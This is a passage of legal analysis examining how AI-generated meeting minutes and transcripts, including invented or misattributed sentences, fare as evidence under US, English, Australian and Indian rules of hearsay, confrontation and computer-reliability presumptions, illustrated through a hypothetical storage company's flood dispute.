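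Suppose a tenant from the next building joined Harbor's meeting and said, "I saw water under that valve on 31 March." The minutes could prove that Harbor heard this on 9 April, but not that there was water on 31 March, unless another exception covered the tenant's words. Some courts also accept information from outsiders if the business had a practice of verifying it, but an AI notetaker does not verify anything. Recorded calls with clients and suppliers nearly always include an outsider, so this limit will affect a large share of AI notes.

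A wrong speaker label can change whether a remark is admitted as evidence. If the software attributes the tenant's remark to Ms Reyes, it appears to come from an employee whose job was to report on the building. Harbor's opponent could then offer the remark as proof that the valve was leaking, and a judge who applied the hearsay rule correctly could admit it because of the wrong label.

Records made for a lawsuit are suspect even when every speaker is an employee. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a train's engineer gave a statement to a railway manager and a state official two days after an accident at a Massachusetts crossing. He died before the trial, and the railway offered the statement in its own defence. The railway routinely took such statements, but the Supreme Court held that this one was not made in the regular course of business because their main use was "in litigating, not in railroading".

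Harbor's weekly meeting took place after the flood, when a claim was already likely, but the managers would have met anyway and the notetaker always ran. That makes the minutes quite different from the engineer's statement. A special meeting held after the customer's lawyer had written, at which managers described their careful maintenance for the recording, would be much closer to *Palmer*. The software has no stake in the lawsuit, but that does not make the record neutral if the speakers have a stake or if a manager chose the instructions for the summary.

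The customer may not need evidence of a motive. According to the rule-makers, as reported in the Michigan Bar Journal (2014), a judge can find a record untrustworthy without evidence from the opponent if the party that prepared it expected litigation and the record favours that party. This inference is weaker if every meeting is recorded automatically, but stronger if the record was edited after the lawyer's letter, which is a reason to keep the first draft.

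### The same minutes as evidence against the company

If the customer offers the minutes, Harbor loses most of these protections. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when the other side offers it. This includes statements an employee made about matters within their job while employed there, and statements the party adopted as its own. The side offering them doesn't have to prove that the speaker had first-hand knowledge, or that the record was routine or made promptly.

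If Ms Reyes really told the meeting, "We skipped the March inspection," the customer can use her words against Harbor. In the same way, Ms Ortega can use Mr Bell's words against the school that employed him. The customer still has to prove that Ms Reyes spoke the words and that the subject was part of her job. Under the rule, the statement alone does not prove that the subject was part of her job, so a transcript in which she introduces herself as the facilities manager is not enough. A contract or payroll record would easily supply the missing proof.

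Now suppose the software invented an admission instead of an inspection, and the minutes read, "Ms Reyes accepted that nobody had inspected the valve since January." She never said it, so it is not her statement. But if the managers approved the minutes, the customer can argue that Harbor adopted the sentence. Adoption depends on outward signs that a party accepted a statement, and a recorded vote is a strong sign. Harbor could tell the jury that nobody had read the text, but that excuse is as awkward for managers as it is for directors.

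Many AI notetakers email a summary to everyone after a meeting, and an opponent may claim that a recipient who did not correct it agreed with it. Courts usually treat silence as adoption only when a reasonable person would have objected. Few people read every automatic summary they receive, so failing to answer one should be weak evidence of agreement. A manager who replies "Great summary, thanks" would find it harder to deny agreeing with it.

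A company that approves minutes without reading them may have trouble using them in its own favour because nobody checked them, and it will also have trouble disowning them when an opponent relies on them.

### Helping a witness who has forgotten

AI notes can also support the testimony of someone who attended the meeting. Rule 803(5), on recorded recollection, applies when a witness once knew about a matter but can no longer remember it well enough to testify fully and accurately. The witness must have made or adopted the record while the matter was fresh in their memory, and the record must accurately reflect what they knew.

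Because software, not a witness, makes an AI transcript, the transcript qualifies as a recorded recollection only if a witness adopted it while the events were fresh in her memory. A secretary who read the minutes the next morning, corrected two names and filed them can probably say that she adopted them. She cannot say so if she first opened the file two years later, to prepare for trial. If the record qualifies, the party that called her may have it read aloud, but only the opposing party may offer it as an exhibit. This limit keeps jurors from taking a written account into the jury room and giving it more weight than testimony they heard only once.

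A lawyer can instead use the notes to refresh the secretary's memory, which requires no hearsay exception. The secretary looks at the notes, puts them aside and testifies from what she now remembers. Her testimony is the evidence, so the notes can be inaccurate, unchecked or somebody else's work. Under Rule 612, the opponent can inspect notes that she uses on the stand, question her about them and put the relevant parts in evidence. If she read them before testifying, the judge decides whether fairness requires giving the opponent the same rights.

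Refreshing a witness's memory with an AI summary is risky because the summary may create a memory instead of reviving one. A secretary who reads an invented statement that Ms Reyes inspected the valve on 1 April may sincerely come to remember hearing it, and then repeat it to the jury under oath. It is safer to ask her what she remembers, and write down the answer, before showing her anything. Opposing counsel should ask her what she read, when she read it, and what she could remember beforehand.

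### More weight for a witness's earlier words

A change to Rule 801 has made it more serious when a transcript misquotes a witness. Until recently, if a witness contradicted an earlier statement, the jury could normally use that statement only to judge whether the witness was believable. The jury could treat the statement as proof of the facts only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury, for example at a hearing or deposition, or if another hearsay rule allowed it as proof.

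The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) removed the oath requirement from Rule 801(d)(1)(A) in an order of 8 April. Under the amended rule, any earlier inconsistent statement can be used as proof if the witness testifies and the other side can cross-examine them about it. The order takes effect on 1 December 2026 and also covers pending cases "insofar as just and practicable". The Judicial Conference describes a procedure in which such amendments take effect automatically unless Congress acts. There is no sign that Congress did, so the new rule should now be in force.

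In a variation of the Harbor example, Ms Reyes testifies and a transcript of the meeting survives. On 9 April she said, "I didn't check the valve on the first," but the software dropped a syllable and wrote, "I did check the valve on the first." At the trial she truthfully says that she did not check it, and Harbor's lawyer confronts her with the transcript. Under the old rule, the jury could have used the transcript to doubt her, but Harbor would still have had no evidence that anyone checked the valve. The new rule allows the transcript itself to be that evidence.

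In the explanatory note that the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) sent to Congress, the rule-makers argue for the change on the grounds that hearsay is far less dangerous when the speaker is in court to answer questions about it. The change also spares jurors a confusing instruction to use a statement for one purpose and ignore it for another. Most of the eight public comments were positive, and the evidence committee approved the amendment eight to one.

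Their argument assumes that the witness really made the earlier statement. For witnesses who deny making it, the note responds that an unrecorded statement is no harder to prove than any other unrecorded fact, that judges can exclude evidence if the difficulty of proving it would mislead the jury, and that the denial itself helps the cross-examiner. These responses are weaker when the software made the error. Ms Reyes can only say that the transcript is wrong, which is also what a dishonest witness would say, and jurors may reason that the software had no motive to lie.

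She has some protection. Harbor must prove she spoke the words, and if the audio exists, the original-recording rule normally requires Harbor to produce it. Under Rule 613(b), she must usually have the chance to explain or deny the statement before Harbor can introduce other evidence of it. According to the note, the rule decides only whether the statement is admissible, not whether it is enough to prove a claim, so a judge could find that one line of an unchecked transcript is too little to support a verdict.

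Maryland's narrower rule, *Rule 5-802.1. Hearsay Exceptions*, allows an earlier inconsistent statement as proof if the witness made it under oath, put it in writing and signed it, or made it while somebody was recording it substantially word for word. The recording of Harbor's meeting would qualify, but an AI summary that Ms Reyes never signed would not, because it doesn't preserve her words.

The new federal rule has no such limit, but a court may still exclude a summary because it is not the witness's own statement. In *United States v. Almonte* (1992), a federal appeals court held that another person's description of what a witness said counts as the witness's statement only if the witness has accepted it. Courts should apply at least as strict a test to a description written by a language model. Otherwise, a sentence such as "Ms Reyes confirmed that the valve was sound" could be used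 as proof of the valve's condition when she had said only "I suppose so".

### Public records and police reports

Government bodies have their own exception, Rule 803(8), which admits a public office's record of its activities, such as a council's minutes of its votes. The rule does not require regular practice or a foundation witness, so a town can usually rely on a certified copy. The opponent again has the burden of showing that the record is untrustworthy. The limit on outsiders' statements also applies, so the minutes can prove that a resident complained about a footbridge but not that the footbridge was unsafe.

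The public-records exception covers what officials observed while they had a legal duty to report it. In criminal cases it excludes observations by the police, so prosecutors cannot use an officer's report in place of the officer's testimony. In *United States v. Oates* (1977), a federal appeals court stopped prosecutors from avoiding this limit by presenting such a report as a business record. Some other courts allow routine entries, such as the serial number of a seized gun, because they leave little room for bias.

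AI drafting does not loosen this limit, and it may make the exception harder to satisfy in civil cases, where police observations can be admitted. A camera's microphone may pick up a remark that the officer did not hear, and the software may include it in the report even though it is not something the officer observed. King County's prosecutors found a draft that described something no one had observed, placing an officer at a scene where the officer had not been.

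The Californian driver's "yeah" became "The driver agreed to a search" in the police report. If he sues the police for an unlawful search, the police can offer the report as a record of what the officer observed, and his "yeah" is admissible against him as his own statement. If a saved first draft shows that software chose the word "agreed", he can argue that the method of preparation makes the sentence untrustworthy.

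The hearsay rule does not apply in some of the proceedings where police reports matter most. Under Rule 1101, federal judges are bound only by the evidence rules on privilege when they issue warrants, hold preliminary hearings, decide on bail or pass sentence. A judge can therefore rely on an AI-drafted report at a bail hearing even if it would be inadmissible at trial.

### The right to confront witnesses

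In criminal trials, the Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, even when a hearsay exception applies. Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors cannot use an absent person's testimonial statement unless that person is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. A statement is testimonial if its main purpose was to establish past events for a later prosecution. A burglary victim's account in a police interview is normally testimonial, while an emergency call for help during the burglary normally is not.

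If a burglary victim does not testify, prosecutors cannot avoid the confrontation problem by offering an AI transcript of her interview instead of a detective's notes. They can, however, use a suspect's own words from a police interview against him without violating his right to confrontation, because he cannot complain that he had no chance to cross-examine himself.

Minutes of ordinary business meetings are seldom testimonial. Whether a record is testimonial depends on why it was made, not on why the police later collected it. Earls criticised the lower court in Lester's case for confusing these two purposes. Verizon probably logged the calls as part of its daily operations, and a later court order for the log did not change that. The same reasoning would apply to Harbor's weekly minutes if prosecutors later charged a manager with a crime.

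The difficult cases involve the person who checks a transcript. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use certificates from analysts who did not testify to prove that a substance was cocaine. Earls gives the example of a blood test, where the machine's printout is not testimonial but the analyst's report interpreting it is. By this reasoning, if a police employee listens to an unclear recording and certifies for the trial that the suspect's companion said "shoot him", the certificate is probably testimonial, and the employee would have to appear in court.

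A transcript straight from the software would have no human author. If courts treat it as raw machine output, the defendant can cross-examine the person who corrected a transcript but has nobody to question about an uncorrected one. Prosecutors would then have a reason not to have transcripts checked, even though the right to cross-examine is meant to ensure that evidence is tested. Courts can avoid this by requiring a human witness to vouch for any transcript of unclear speech that prosecutors offer as evidence.

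That witness also needs to have listened to the recording. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert cannot pass on an absent analyst's testimonial statements as the basis for an opinion. According to Furman's report, lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such statements without repeating them, and most appear to forbid it. A phonetics expert who only read a colleague's notes on the recording could therefore face a successful objection. The expert can avoid this by listening to the recording and forming an independent opinion.

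## The same record in the courts of England, Australia and India

Harbor Storage would face different obstacles in using the minutes of 9 April as evidence if its valve had burst in Manchester, Sydney or Mumbai. Suppose the other facts are the same: the software invented the sentence "She had inspected the valve on 1 April and found no fault", the managers approved the minutes unread, the tool has deleted the audio, and nobody can find Ms Reyes. An English civil court would probably admit the sentence, and the parties would then argue about its value. In Australia, Harbor could rely on a presumption about its software, while in India it would need a certificate.

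### English civil cases

Since January 1997, when section 1 of the Civil Evidence Act 1995 came into force, English civil courts have not been able to exclude evidence merely because it is hearsay. The section covers hearsay "of whatever degree", so Harbor does not have to find an exception for each layer of hearsay in the minutes. It should tell the customer that it intends to rely on hearsay. If it doesn't, the judge can penalise it in costs or give the minutes less weight, but cannot exclude them for that reason.

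Proving where the minutes came from is also easy. Under section 9, once an officer of the company signs a certificate that the minutes are part of its records, the court can receive them without further proof. The officer need not have attended the meeting or know how the notetaker works. The customer can ask the judge to direct that section 9 does not apply to these minutes. Harbor might then have to call the secretary, who would have to admit that she never read the draft.

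Section 8 lets a party prove a statement in a document by producing a copy, even if the original no longer exists. The Act counts an audio file as a document, and a copy is anything onto which the document's information has been copied "by whatever means". A transcript could therefore qualify as a copy of a recording, although it could not under the American rules. But the court must approve how a party authenticates the copy, and a judge who could play the audio would have little reason to accept an unchecked transcript.

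The real dispute is about how much weight the minutes should get. Section 4 lets the judge consider anything that bears on reliability and lists six matters. Some help Harbor, because it has a good reason for not calling Ms Reyes and the routine deletion of the audio does not look like an attempt to hide anything. Others help the customer, because the minutes are an edited account and involve multiple hearsay. None of the six covers whether anybody made the original statement at all. The customer's best argument relies on the Act's definition of that statement as "the underlying statement (if any)". The words "if any" allow for the possibility that nobody reported an inspection, in which case the judge has no statement to weigh.

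The customer can support this argument with the same evidence as in an American court, such as the notetaker's access log. This openness suits courts where a judge nearly always sits without a jury and gives reasons for believing one document over another. But it also means that an opponent who does not suspect the software may never raise the point.

### English criminal cases

Suppose that the flood injured a worker and prosecutors charge Harbor with a safety offence. They offer a different invented sentence from the minutes: "Ms Reyes accepted that nobody had inspected the valve since January." The hearsay rule still restricts evidence in criminal trials, so they need a legal basis for admitting the sentence.

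Section 117 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 admits statements in business documents. Someone must have created or received the document in the course of business, and the person who supplied the information must have had, or may reasonably be supposed to have had, personal knowledge of it. Nobody supplied the information here, which is a problem for the prosecutors even though a judge could easily suppose that a facilities manager knew about inspections. The judge can also exclude the statement if its source, or the way the document was created, makes its reliability doubtful.

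Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, only a person can make a statement, so a court may instead treat the sentence as the software's output. Section 129 covers representations made "otherwise than by a person" whose accuracy depends on information a person supplied, and prosecutors must prove that this information was accurate. That works well for a program that calculates interest from figures a clerk typed in, because a wrong figure produces a wrong answer.

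Section 129 works badly for AI minutes because it only requires proof that the information given to the machine was accurate. A separate presumption covers what the machine did with that information. Prosecutors might prove that everything the managers said on 9 April was true, and the invented admission would still be false.

### The presumption that computers work

English law presumes that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The foreword to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on changing the rule, describes this presumption as "the computer is always right" until someone shows otherwise. If the opposing party shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on it must prove that it worked.

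Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party offering a computer-produced document to show that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and the section was replaced by the presumption that the computer was operating properly.

The Post Office's Horizon accounting system reported false shortfalls in branch accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted many of the subpostmasters who ran the branches. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) puts the reported convictions at more than 900. In 2024 Parliament passed an Act quashing most of those that still stood. Subpostmasters could deny taking the money, but to show a fault in Horizon they needed technical records held by the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu. Seema Misra challenged the system at her trial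 in 2010, but the jury convicted her.

People disagree about how much the presumption contributed. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the 1999 repeal made computer evidence unreasonably hard to rebut. But Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. The presumption may still have shaped what lawyers thought they had to prove. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it mainly criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. The government accepted that a new rule would not stop a party from misleading a court, according to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*. The presumption is therefore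 better seen as one cause among several.

### Where the reform stands

In May 2022 a minister said the government had no plans to review the presumption because it "has wide application and is rebuttable" (Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022)). The call for evidence followed in January 2025 and closed that April. The ministry proposed to cover only evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to leave out what a device captures, such as text messages and video. The reform would therefore cover an AI summary but not an audio file. A transcript could be classed as either kind of evidence, because it is meant to reproduce captured words, but a recogniser generates text when it fills in unclear ones. For that reason, the reform should include transcripts.

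Peers then tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill, proposing in February 2026 to bring back section 69 (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). Their redrafted amendment of 10 March, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, would have abolished the presumption. Courts could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was "reasonably satisfied" that it was reliable. The Conservative front bench agreed that the presumption should be abolished. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to act through court rules.

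On 1 May the committee that writes those rules approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. The minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), describe the draft as promoting compliance with sections 117 and 129, so it would not abolish the presumption. Members worried about "potentially severe consequences" if parties had to prove in every case that a computer worked. The next set of amendments, The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026, mostly took effect on 5 October and did not change the rules on hearsay. The presumption therefore still applies. On its page in September, the ministry still promised a summary of the responses "in due course".

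Ministers have also not settled the status of the courts' own AI transcripts. In January 2026 the justice minister Sarah Sackman was asked whether such transcripts would be treated the same as human ones on appeal. She replied that the courts service would have to define their evidential status and arrange human review before using them widely (Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Proceedings* (2026)).

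### Software that invents text while working properly

Horizon's false shortfalls came from software faults, but a language model can write a plausible, false sentence about an inspection while working as designed. The error rates that researchers have measured all come from software that was working properly.

The presumption could mean only that the notetaker ran as designed, which is probably true but is almost no evidence of whether Ms Reyes mentioned an inspection. If it instead means that the output is accurate, courts would be presuming something that tests contradict. The first reading is closer to the ministry's wording, and under it a party should still have to show that this kind of software writes accurate minutes.

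Bringing back section 69 would not have solved the problem. Harbor could have shown that its notetaker was operating properly and that nobody had misused it, and the invented sentence would have met the section's test. The March amendment was better suited to AI because it concerned whether the evidence was reliable rather than whether the machine was working properly.

Two responses to the call for evidence suggest narrower presumptions. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, would confine the presumption to instruments that courts already recognise as trustworthy. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, propose three levels of scrutiny. Probabilistic systems, which include speech recognisers and language models, would face the strictest, with the burden on the prosecution. The proposal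 would still leave open how a person can contest an error without proper access to the system that made it, a question Baroness Kidron put to the minister in March in an exchange reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

### Australia

Australia's Evidence Act 1995 applies in the federal courts, and several states, including New South Wales and Victoria, have nearly identical Acts. The Act keeps the rule against hearsay, but section 69 makes a broad exception for business records. The information must come, directly or indirectly, from someone who had "or might reasonably be supposed" to have had personal knowledge of the fact. As in England, it is easy to suppose that Ms Reyes had this knowledge because of her job.

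Harbor still has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the information came from her. But section 183 lets a judge examine a document and draw reasonable inferences from it when deciding whether it is admissible under the Act. The judge can therefore consider the sentence in the minutes that says she reported an inspection, even if the software invented it. To challenge that sentence, the customer needs outside evidence, such as a transcript that does not mention an inspection. The exception does not cover records prepared for litigation, but that should not exclude the minutes of a routine weekly meeting.

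Before the Act, the High Court treated a transcript mainly as an aid to understanding the tape (*Butera v Director of Public Prosecutions*, 1987). Section 48 lets a party prove the words on a recording by tendering a document that "is or purports to be" a transcript, whether or not the recording is available, so even an unchecked AI transcript can be evidence of the words. The other side can play any surviving audio to contradict it, and the judge can exclude the transcript if its unfairness or potential to mislead substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

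Sections 146 and 147 contain Australia's version of the computer presumption. They apply when a party offers a machine-made document and asserts that the device produced a particular outcome, for example that an AI notetaker accurately wrote down what people said. Under either section, the court presumes that the device produced that outcome on the occasion in question unless the opponent offers enough evidence to raise a doubt. Section 146 requires that it be reasonably open to the court to find that such a device, properly used, ordinarily produces that outcome. Section 147 removes this condition for business records if the business used the device for its own purposes.

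The Australian presumption suits AI better than the English one in one respect. It concerns what the device produced, so the customer can challenge it by showing a second invented sentence in the same minutes, without identifying any fault in the software. Harbor then has to prove accuracy without the presumption. But section 147 gives a business the presumption before anyone has tested its notetaker, and the Act gives a photocopier as its example of a reliable device, in a note to section 146.

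The Act also partly addresses Kidron's question. Under sections 166 to 169, a party can ask to examine a computer record and test how the other side produced and kept it, or ask for a witness who was involved. If the other side refuses without good reason, the court can exclude the evidence. These powers are less useful when an outside supplier runs the model and has since replaced it.

Court guidance does not yet account for text that transcription software invents. The Supreme Court of New South Wales's practice note on generative AI, which took effect in February 2025, bars the use of generative AI in writing affidavits and witness statements, but exempts software that merely provides transcription. That exemption assumes that transcription adds no content of its own, but speech recognition software can insert sentences where the recording is silent.

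### India

India replaced its Evidence Act of 1872 with the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam 2023, which took effect on 1 July 2024. Section 63 admits computer output without the original if four conditions are met. The organisation must have used the computer regularly for its activities, and must have regularly fed in information of the relevant kind. The computer must have been operating properly, or any fault must not have affected the record. The output must reproduce or derive from the information fed in. These conditions come from a section of England's Civil Evidence Act 1968 that the UK Parliament has since repealed.

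Harbor must submit a certificate each time it offers the minutes. The person in charge of the device or the activity completes one part, and an expert completes the other. The certificate identifies the record, describes how the computer produced it and gives its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If someone later changes even one letter, the file will no longer match the code.

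In *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar v Kailash Kushanrao Gorantyal* (2020), the Supreme Court held under the similar section of the old Act that the certificate is mandatory unless the party brings the original device to court. Harbor cannot bring a supplier's servers to court, so it needs a certificate. If the supplier refuses to help with one, Harbor can ask the court to order it.

In the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot said the British minister had told peers that India requires parties to authenticate evidence through a strict statutory process. The process is strict about where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it. A transcript file still has a valid hash if it contains invented sentences, and a notetaker that invents text is still operating properly. The signatories also need only state matters to the best of their knowledge and belief.

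The customer's best objection is that the minutes fail the fourth condition, because the sentence about the inspection does not derive from anything said at the meeting. Without the audio, the certificate will not help the judge decide whether the sentence came from the meeting. The customer should also dispute the minutes early, since section 57 treats an electronic record from proper custody as primary evidence "unless it is disputed".

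### Who must prove what

The table shows how each court treats the invented sentences. In the English criminal case, prosecutors offer the minutes against Harbor. In the other cases, Harbor offers them against the customer.

| Court | The party offering the minutes must show | The opponent's best reply | Who must prove that the software was accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, civil | That they are company records; an officer's certificate is enough | There was no underlying statement, so the sentence deserves no weight | Nobody at the admission stage; the judge weighs reliability |
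| England, criminal | Under section 117, a person with knowledge supplied the information; under section 129, the information was accurate | Nobody supplied it, and the way the software wrote the minutes makes them unreliable | The prosecution, but only after evidence that the software may not have worked properly |
| Australia | That they are business records based on information from someone with knowledge | Other errors in the minutes raise a doubt about the notetaker's output | Harbor, but only after evidence raises that doubt |
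| India | The four conditions in section 63, with a two-part certificate | The sentence does not derive from anything fed into the computer | Nobody at the admission stage; the certificate covers proper operation |
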